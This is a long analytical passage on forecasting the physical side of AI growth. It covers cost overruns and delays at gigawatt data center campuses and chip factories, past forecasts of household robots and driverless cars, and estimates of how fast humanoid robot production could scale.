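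A gigawatt campus is harder to classify because workers install its servers much as they install panels at a solar farm, but build the rest to suit the location. Solar farms show that this mixture can still become cheaper. Pratama and colleagues found that each doubling in the size of a solar project cut its cost per kilowatt by 21.5%, because the panels could share more equipment. The campus should improve more like a solar farm if developers repeat one standard hall many times, and more like a nuclear plant if they redesign each site or if new chips keep forcing changes to the cooling and power supply. Developers might also avoid the largest units by spreading a training run over several smaller sites.

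Pratama and colleagues found that each doubling in the number of power plant units cut the cost of utility-scale solar by 22%, but the cost of simple gas plants by only 3.4% and that of more efficient combined-cycle gas plants by 1.4%. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to make generating equipment much cheaper for data centers that rely on new gas plants.

Electricity transmission fits less well. Its large units and high count of conflict words both predict slow improvement, but its performance has improved at close to the median rate for the technologies that Benson and Magee measured.

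Chips can keep improving quickly even though the factories that make them are slow and expensive to build, so a forecaster needs separate estimates for how good chips will be and how many the industry can make. If demand suddenly exceeds the capacity of existing factories, the estimate of chip quality may still be right while the estimate of supply is off by several years.

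## Do AI data centers run late and over budget like other megaprojects?

A gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars, and projects of that size usually cost more and take longer than planned. The largest AI data centers have also tended to run late since 2024, but mostly by months rather than years. It is much less clear whether they have gone over budget, because companies rarely publish both a budget and a final cost for the same site.

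### Overruns by type of project

The best-known data on overruns comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that his group's dataset has grown from the 258 projects it published in 2002 to more than 16,000. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 8.5% of projects met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner says that just under half came in on budget.

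These shares depend on which projects are in the sample. Of the 3,022 projects in Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects*, 27% were on budget and 2.8% were both on budget and on time. Information technology (IT) projects account for part of the better result in the larger database. Nearly half of the 11,011 projects in a 2025 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues were IT projects, and only about 41% of those went over budget, according to Percival's *When IT projects go wild*.

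Cost overruns vary widely by project type. The table takes the book's figures from Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns*, and a forum post titled *How big energy projects get done*. The figures exclude inflation and compare the final cost with the estimate made just before the final go-ahead. The figure for rail comes from the 2002 study.

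| Type of project | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| IT | 73% |
| Buildings | 62% |
| Rail | 45% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Average cost overruns can hide very different risks. Of the nuclear plants, 55% went over budget by at least 50%, and the average overrun among those plants was 204%. Only 18% of IT projects had overruns that large, but the average among them was 447%. These figures imply that the other 82% of IT projects finished about 9% under budget on average, so hardly any IT projects had an overrun close to the overall mean of 73%.

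The 2025 study *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* models cost overruns with a Pareto curve, in which the chance that a project's final cost exceeds x times its estimate is proportional to x^(−α). For IT, Percival reports an α of 0.92. When α is 1 or less, the curve has no finite mean, so the average overrun may not settle as researchers add more projects. Most of these projects involved software for a particular organization, so the result is more relevant to companies that rebuild their own systems around AI than to those buying standard servers. It does show that computing projects can run far over budget.

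### Criticisms of the data

In 2018, two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, called some of Flyvbjerg's findings myths and accused him of choosing data selectively. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

Researchers disagree about which budget to measure an overrun from. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the time of signing the main contracts, which usually gives a smaller overrun because that budget is set later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but that the earlier one shows whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost. The earlier budget also suits a forecaster deciding how far to trust a plan for a new data center.

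The critics also objected that the original 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and point out that they said so in 2002. They argue that the true overruns are probably larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers may hide bad results. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since notorious failures can also attract auditors and leave long public records. They answer the charge of selective data by saying that they included every project with valid and reliable figures. Outsiders can't fully check this, because many sources supplied their data in confidence.

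Other studies support the direction of the findings. In the group's data, 86% of transport projects went over budget, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects found that 95% went over budget, even when measured against the later baseline. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found overruns in only 65% of the 51 projects for which it collected data itself, but a higher average overrun of 52%.

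Little Bunker's *Investment risk for energy infrastructure* (2025) describes a separate Boston University study of 662 energy projects of ten types, including power plants and transmission lines. The projects cost 40% more than expected on average and took almost two years longer than planned. Nuclear plants carried the highest risk and solar plants the lowest, as in Flyvbjerg's data.

### Turning past overruns into a forecast

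Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, turns the outside view into a budget. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class of similar projects that other people have already completed.
2. Record the overrun of each project and work out how often overruns of each size occurred.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in this distribution. It belongs near the middle unless there is good evidence that it is safer or riskier than usual.
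4. Choose an acceptable risk of going over budget, and raise the estimate by enough to reduce the risk to that level. This increase is the uplift.

Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures* illustrates the first step, choosing a reference class, with 195 rail projects, from French high-speed lines to a branch of the Chicago system. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of an overrun then raises the estimate by the overrun percentage that only a fifth of those projects exceeded. The British government uses uplifts of this kind for transport projects, and the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes an effort to base them on more projects. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, notes that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. For AI data centers, choosing the reference class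 is the hardest step.

### A one-gigawatt campus in two classes

Applying the method to a typical one-gigawatt campus requires knowing how much of its $38 billion up-front cost is for construction. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that owning one costs about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. The yearly cost includes 24% of the purchase price of servers and network equipment, which wear out quickly, and 13% of the facility's. These figures imply roughly $24 billion up front for servers and networking and $14 billion for everything else. An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), also put everything except computing hardware at $14 billion, although its total was higher.

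Suppose that servers arrive at the expected price and only the $14 billion is at risk. If the ratio of final to estimated cost follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can overshoot much further than they undershoot, then

uplift = (1 + m) · e^(zσ − σ²/2) − 1

Here m is the mean overrun and σ measures how widely results vary. The value of z is 0 for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 0.84 for an 80% chance. The example below assumes a σ of 0.5 for buildings and 0.3 for fossil-fuel plants, whose overruns are less often extreme. For nuclear plants, it instead fits a Pareto curve to the figures for large overruns.

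| Class for the $14 billion | Uplift, 50% chance | Uplift, 80% chance | Campus cost, 50% chance | Campus cost, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 43% | 118% | $44 billion | $54 billion |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 11% | 43% | $40 billion | $44 billion |
| Nuclear power plants | 57% | 150% | $46 billion | $59 billion |

Treating the campus as a building leads to a much larger uplift than treating it as a fossil-fuel plant, partly because Flyvbjerg's buildings include museums, concert halls and skyscrapers. The Sydney Opera House, for example, cost 1,400% more than estimated. A data hall is plainer, and the same developer may build many of them, so it is probably among the less risky buildings in that class. The label "power plants" is no more helpful on its own, since it could mean an uplift of 43% or 150% for the same level of risk.

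The assumption about server prices could also be wrong. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage could therefore add billions to a budget even if construction went to plan.

### Planned and actual dates

In November 2025 Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company plans to forecast when five American sites would reach one gigawatt of total power. The table compares those forecasts with later estimates, and adds four cases in which the original date came from a company or a building permit.

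| Site and milestone | Expected | Actual or latest estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 chips | Late summer 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| CoreWeave Norway, one building | Summer 2025 | By late July 2025 | None |
| CoreWeave Dalton, one building | First half of 2025 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 4–8 months |
| Amazon's New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
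| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Stargate Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | May 2026 or later | At least 2 months |
| Stargate Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 | About 4 months |
| Meta's Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | Probably not by late November | Over 6 months |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, 1 GW | March 2026 | Probably not by late November | Over 8 months |

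All five gigawatt forecasts were too early, although Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site a borderline case. The later estimates come mainly from three of Epoch AI's site records, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. These estimates cover the power available to computing equipment, and cooling and other needs add 20–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At Prometheus, 676 megawatts for computing equipment in late November 2026 therefore meant roughly 810 to 1,010 megawatts in total.

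xAI, now SpaceXAI, built both Colossus sites in Memphis. gentic.news' *Colossus xAI Memphis* is the source for the promise of late summer 2024 for the first one. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the company filled a disused appliance factory with chips in 122 days. The second site also started quickly. In Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the analysts at SemiAnalysis thought it might go from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt in three months. By Epoch AI's dates, it took about eight.

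The two CoreWeave cases come from Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), which copies Epoch AI's data. The building in Dalton, Georgia, still had no cooling units in August 2025, two months after the promised date. Both sites are small, at 28 and 42 megawatts of computing power, so size does not explain why only one was late.

How serious these delays look depends on the baseline, as it does in the dispute over Flyvbjerg's data. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took roughly 10–30% longer than forecast to reach a gigawatt, measured from the start of land clearing, while the book reports that nuclear plants took 65% longer than planned. Measured from November 2025, when Epoch AI made its forecasts, the remaining work took 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as expected. The start date can also be uncertain. Epoch AI dates land clearing at New Carlisle to February 2024, while DataCenterNews' *AWS's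 $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction began in September 2024.

Some of the actual dates are also partly assumptions. *Data centers buildout speeds* explains that Epoch AI normally assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the building lacks power or cooling. The November date for the last two buildings at Abilene is an extrapolation from earlier ones, because Oracle, which owns the chips, gave no date. A delay of a month or two is therefore within the uncertainty, but chance alone is unlikely to have made all five forecasts too early.

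### Projects that never start

A broader satellite survey, SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), is more favorable to the builders. It examined 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that typical construction times had fallen by five months and that large campuses took no longer than smaller sites. SynMax sells forecasts based on this data, but its result is consistent with Amazon and xAI building gigawatt sites in about two years or less.

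These times cover only projects where work began. Developers had announced that nearly 600 projects, with a combined capacity of over 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected about 200 of them, with around 10 gigawatts, to open that year. Some of the rest may open later, but others may never have had firm plans. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" whose developers ask for electricity without definite plans to build.

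Flyvbjerg's data can't measure the risk that a project is never finished, because it includes only completed projects. An uplift might correct the cost estimate for a campus that gets built, but a forecaster who adds up announced campuses also has to allow for the ones that don't. A four-month delay to every project would make computing capacity follow the same growth curve four months later, whereas the curve would be lower if two-thirds of the projects never opened.

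Companies can also hide delays by changing their targets. SynMax's *You knew before the Financial Times did* says that developers often announce an opening date years ahead and then quietly move it, so SynMax tracks both the original and current dates. Its data led the Financial Times to report that many sites due in 2026 could be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it.

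### Causes of delay

Power has caused more trouble than buildings or chips. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests. At least three of the seven Stargate sites avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But the wait for the most efficient gas turbines also reached seven years, so Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene site, bought smaller ones derived from jet engines.

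Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene about a year after starting their structures, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. But during the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates they did not start operating until May, and Cleanview reported they were still not online in June. Amazon was the first to reach a gigawatt, using power from the grid.

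There is little sign that late chips delayed these sites. Oracle began delivering server racks to Abilene in June 2025, three months before the first building was fully running. xAI had chips before it had the electricity to run them, and Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* says the company therefore brought its equipment into use in stages. New Carlisle still lacked some of its generators in February 2026. The causes of the delays at Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are unclear.

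Local opposition and permitting have delayed several projects and may have stopped others before construction. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on a proposed Amazon site because of unanswered questions. Lordstown, also in Ohio, banned future data centers. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate campus, which could delay the project by years. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* describes how the Texas developer Fermi paused work while waiting for an air permit. The permit came in February 2026, but satellite images showed little construction afterward, so it may not have been the only obstacle.

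In Memphis, xAI ran more gas turbines than its permit allowed and faced lawsuits. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that the company then bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi to get around local resistance. Residents have also asked for a one-year pause on new data centers, but Baxtel's *xAI* reports that the city council postponed its vote a second time in October 2026.

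Lack of money had not clearly delayed any of the largest sites. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026, but Microsoft took over the capacity. In August, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's plans. However, five large technology companies were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. They would need to borrow or draw on savings, which would make construction more sensitive to a fall in investors' confidence. Companies could most easily cancel campuses for which they had not yet ordered equipment, so cancellations might not affect computing capacity for a year or two.

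### Which class fits?

In cost, a campus is more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant, because most of the money buys standard equipment from factories. Even if the $14 billion for everything except servers and networking rose by 62%, the mean overrun for buildings, the whole campus would cost only about 23% more.

The available cost figures can't yet show whether AI data centers run over budget. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all come to about $38 million per megawatt of computing power, which suggests that they reflect a standard price rather than each site's spending. The clearest sign of high costs comes from Crusoe, whose chief executive put its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a building without its own power plant at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The difference may be the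 price of avoiding the wait for a grid connection rather than an overrun, but Crusoe's original budget is not public, so there is no way to check.

Parts that make up little of a data center's cost can still delay the whole project. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein attributes about 6% of a site's cost to generators and turbines and 5% to transformers. In Epoch AI's model, servers and networking cost nearly $6 billion a year to own. If they sat idle for five months waiting for power, the loss would be about as large as a 17% overrun on the rest of the campus. Grid connections and power plants are therefore better guides than buildings to when a data center will start operating.

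A campus can open in stages, which gives it an advantage over a large power plant. The first building at Abilene was running 16 months after land clearing began, over a year before the last building's expected completion. A nuclear reactor produces nothing until the whole plant is ready. Developers lose this advantage if every building depends on the same unfinished substation or pipeline.

### Chip factories

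The factories that make the chips can fall much further behind schedule than the data centers that use them. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to start production at its first Arizona factory in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, but production began in late 2024. Intel said in 2022 that its first Ohio factory would open in 2025, but three years later it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031.

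Intel slowed construction partly to match demand, so its delay doesn't show that the factory couldn't have been built sooner. But the two cases suggest that forecasts of chip supply need a wider range of dates than forecasts for a single data center campus. If a turbine is late, a data center developer can look for another kind of generator, but a chip designer whose supplier has no spare capacity may have to wait years for a new factory.

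## What happened to forecasts of household and general-purpose robots?

Much of AI's effect on the physical economy depends on capable robots, which people have been forecasting since the 1960s. Nearly all forecasts that machines would do general housework by a particular date were too optimistic, but forecasts of a machine for a single chore were much more accurate.

### From "household slaves" to a robot in every home

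*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) asked a panel of automation experts by when each of 25 developments would have a 50% chance of having happened. One was the widespread use of robots to collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve as "household slaves". The developments appear to be listed in order of the panel's median answers, and this one falls between items dated 1979 and 1990, so the typical expert probably expected it in the 1980s. Yet the report also listed household robots among the things the world might have by 2100, so the panel may have settled on a date without agreeing on what a household robot was.

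Three years later Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, called it virtually certain that city dwellers in 2000 would live among "numerous automata". But most of his examples were information systems, such as automated libraries, credit cards and machine translation, and several of them did arrive. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* was more specific about housework, describing robots that would wash dishes, vacuum rugs, clean windows and cut the grass by 2000. It also mentioned a computer-controlled arm that could already "see" a ball, which may have made the household robots seem close. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecast was safer because they expected housekeeping to be either automated or merely more mechanized, and a better dishwasher would meet the second condition.

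Narrower forecasts came closer. In 1971 an Indiana newspaper article, quoted by Gizmodo, predicted robot vacuum cleaners by 2000, though it also predicted electric cars on magnetic highways. iRobot began selling its Roomba in 2002, so the vacuum cleaner forecast easily passes the timing test that Mullins used. In 1964 Isaac Asimov wrote that robots would be neither common nor very good in 2014, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014). He imagined a large, clumsy robot housemaid as an exhibit at a world's fair. Scientific American (2014) credited him with anticipating household robots that do only one job.

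Some of the optimists knew robots well, including Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation made the first industrial robot, the Unimate. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that a Unimate poured a beer on *The Tonight Show*, but that American manufacturers had plenty of workers and were reluctant to buy a costly, unproven machine. In his 1989 book *Robotics in Service*, Engelberger argued that robots would move from factories into hospitals and homes. His next company sold a robot that carried meals and medicines in hospitals, but the home robot he wanted to build for elderly people never reached the market.

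The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts for robots on computing power. In *Robot* (1999) he expected general-purpose robots by about 2010, with abilities like those of a lizard and computers that could carry out roughly 3,000 million instructions per second. These robots would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage. A second generation, around 2020, would run at about 100,000 million instructions per second and learn from experience, as a mouse does. Two more generations would follow, the last matching people by about 2040. Ordinary desktop processors passed his first figure before 2005 and his second by about 2010, both earlier than he expected, but in 2026 people still can't buy the robot he forecast for 2010.

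Bill Gates also reasoned from computing in *A Robot in Every Home*, published in Scientific American at the end of 2006, where he compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. Gates set no date himself, but he reported that South Korea's government hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, and that the Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be a $50 billion industry by 2025. South Korea missed its target. The industry grew, but mostly through sales of robot vacuum cleaners. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them for vacuuming. Even at $500 each, these would have brought in only about $16 billion.

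### Cautious predictions and Tesla's targets

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many of them give the earliest year something could happen. He reviewed them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and again in August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The table shows his main predictions about household robots.

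| Ability | Lab demonstration, no earlier than | Product, no earlier than | Brooks's assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 | 2030 if expensive, 2035 if affordable | No lab demonstration |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Helping elderly people with several physical tasks | No date | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

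This record shows that Brooks was right to be cautious, but not that he can tell when the robots will arrive, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is wrong only if it happens sooner. He also scored his 2028 predictions more than a year early. He concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Tesla's targets for its humanoid robot, Optimus, were much more ambitious. Elon Musk announced the robot in 2021 and showed a working prototype in 2022. In March 2025 he told employees that Tesla aimed to build at least 5,000 that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Tesla fell far short of the first target, and Musk said in January 2026 that the robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that all companies together made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, about a third of Tesla's target for 2026.

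### Why robots lagged behind computers

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec pointed out that programmers could make a computer play checkers like an adult but could not give it the sight and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been refining animals' perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years. These skills are therefore extremely sophisticated, even though people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer and may be simpler to reproduce.

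A more practical explanation is that checkers has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games overnight. A robot learning to pick up cups has to practice on real ones or in a simulation that may get friction and soft materials wrong. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move and how hard they press. Companies have to create that record, often by having people steer robots through tasks. The startup Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, equivalent to one robot working nonstop for about 14 months.

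Household robots also need to be very reliable. If clearing a table takes 50 movements and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% it will succeed about 95% of the time, which still means a mistake at about one table in 20. A factory can reduce errors by presenting the same part in the same position and keeping people out of the way, but a family can't organize its home like that.

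Safety is another problem for walking robots. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making the robot lighter, but Brooks points out that a light robot is too weak to support an elderly person, one of the main jobs companies propose for humanoids.

Robot hands have improved more slowly than any other important part of a robot. In 2018 Brooks judged that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years. Since then, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, but hands with fingers have made little progress. A suction cup bends to fit the object, so the robot mainly needs to choose where to place the cup. A robot with fingers has to sense and adjust their force throughout the grasp, and each powered joint adds a motor, a gearbox and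 another part that can break. The PR2, a two-armed research robot that could fold towels, cost $400,000 in 2010.

### What learned control has changed

Engineers used to program a robot's movements for particular objects in known positions. Since about 2023, companies have been training models that produce the movements directly from camera images and a written or spoken instruction. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so it can recognize things like cups before it is trained on robot data.

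Learned control has extended what robots can do in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Learned control can also make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière note that the company's robots have done high-precision tasks with basic grippers instead of humanlike hands.

Factories have begun to use humanoids for repetitive jobs. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation. The work was regular, but it was a single task in a place engineers had prepared for it.

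Most humanoids were doing less than this in 2026. Denain and Rivière concluded in April that most could do little useful work and that customers were buying them mainly for research or marketing. In August Brooks dismissed many demonstrations as theater because the "homes" in the videos had wide, clear paths and no people. Companies planning to put humanoids in customers' homes also planned to have a person operate them remotely for at least some of the work.

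Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, since cameras do not record force or touch. He expects robots in regular use to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. The success with simple grippers suggests that cameras may be enough for many light tasks. It is weaker evidence about lifting a person out of bed, where a robot must constantly control its force.

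### Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless cars help show how much of the delay comes from software, because the machine already worked. A car has only three main controls, for steering, power and braking, and manufacturers had been mass-producing cars for a century. Even so, forecasts were far too optimistic. Brooks has kept a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. By January 2026 the dates of 18 had passed, and by his reckoning none had come true. Ford, for example, promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

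Tesla kept missing its target dates. It began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each. In October Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, and a month later he promised only to double the fleet.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has done much better. It started carrying the public without a driver in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was operating in five US cities. In 2014 the internet pioneer Vint Cerf said in an Elon University survey that self-driving cars were very likely by 2025, and he was right if his prediction is read modestly. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service appeared to offer this eight years early, but he doesn't count it as driverless because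 people help the cars remotely.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Software can therefore drive more safely than people, at least where Waymo operates. The evidence is weaker for freeways because most of those miles were on city streets.

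Freeways have been harder for Waymo than city streets. It withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, then put them back. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars continued to run on city streets.

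Rare situations also cause trouble in cities. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but some stopped to ask a remote worker for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Because the cars run the same software, a whole fleet can hesitate at once, whereas one unsure human driver delays a single street. Waymo also pays people about $20 to do small tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. The company does not publish how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't tell how much labor the cars have saved.

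Driverless cars took about 11 years to go from the start of Google's project to a public service in one favorable area, and six more to reach half a million rides a week. Uber handles more than 30 million trips a day worldwide. The software could already handle ordinary driving at the start of those six years, and much of the time went into mapping cities, buying cars, getting permits and dealing with unusual events.

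### Was the obstacle software or hardware?

One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its software is to let a person control it. If it can then do the job, its body is good enough and the missing part is software. In 2008, Stanford researchers tidied a living room with a two-armed robot called PR1, which a person controlled remotely. The robot was slow and expensive, but the demonstration suggests that software has been the main technical obstacle to light housework for nearly two decades.

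Heavier or more delicate work fails the same test. According to Brooks, current humanoids run for minutes rather than hours on a battery, cannot get up after a fall and are unsafe to stand near while they walk. A skilled operator can't fix these problems. No robot has the combination of strength, touch and gentleness needed to help someone onto a toilet, so robotic elder care requires better hardware as well as better software.

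Cost is part of the hardware problem, and it has recently fallen. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, with a basic model priced at about $1,600. That drop looks more like the history of solar panels than that of flying cars. But a cheap robot may still be useless in a kitchen if its hands are poor.

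The failed forecasts of household robots fit poorly in the physical-technology class because they were largely failed forecasts of software. Forecasters assumed that faster computers would soon let robots see and move as well as animals. If learned control removes the software obstacle, forecasts based on the old record will be too pessimistic about light work in homes and warehouses. But the software is decades late even though computers improved faster than Moravec expected, so the record, like Kurzweil's, is also a reason to doubt forecasts of some software milestones.

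### How fast could companies build robots?

If the software did become good enough, manufacturing would determine how quickly robots spread. Denain and Rivière considered a scenario in which robots suddenly became useful for most manual work and demand was almost unlimited. They left out the possibilities that robots would help build more robots or that very advanced AI would manage the expansion.

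They first looked at how sudden demand had affected the production of other complex goods. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock. The last column gives the second factor divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
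| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. They assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 and applying the result for three years gives roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

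The answer depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, but it started from a tiny base, and most customers don't need the robots to work. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles only about every eight years. If humanoid production were growing at that rate when the shock came, the same method would give about 0.7 to 2.7 million humanoids a year in 2030.

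The second approach was to look for bottlenecks. In China a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 of Tesla's largest plants. The estimate relies partly on the target output of an American humanoid factory that was producing at most 5% of that target. But the implied output per square foot is close to that of car factories, which makes the estimate more believable.

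Precision gearboxes, which turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint, would limit production of humanoid robots the most. The world makes about 3 million a year of the type used in a robot's thighs, and each humanoid in the study needs six, so current output would support 500,000 humanoids a year. A second type, common in elbows, gives the same limit. Both calculations assume that nobody else buys these gearboxes. Robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes in total, though those for fingers are smaller. Most other parts would not limit production. Manufacturers already make billions of cameras and batteries, for example.

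Gearbox production can expand because it doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip factories. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 under current plans, and think a demand shock could increase it 10 to 30 times. Given the limits on both factories and gearboxes, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

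These numbers allow a check on a forecast that Brooks mentions. The chief executive of a humanoid company expects humanoid robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year three years later, factories would make about 4.5 to 7.5 million robots worldwide over those three years. The forecast would fail even if the software were ready in 2027 and every robot went to an American home.

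For the physical milestone, the growth rate after 2030 matters more than the starting point. If companies were making 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and doubled output every year, they would have made a billion by early 2037. Starting from 2 million a year would delay that by a little over two years. If they started from 10 million a year but doubled output only every two years, they would not reach a billion until 2041.

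## In which direction have forecasts about AI itself missed?

Forecasts of chip prices have a good record, but forecasts of AI do not, even though AI is part of computing. Early AI researchers were too optimistic, expecting machines to match people within a few decades. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated AI, at least in what it can do on a computer and how much customers will pay for it.

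### The early optimists

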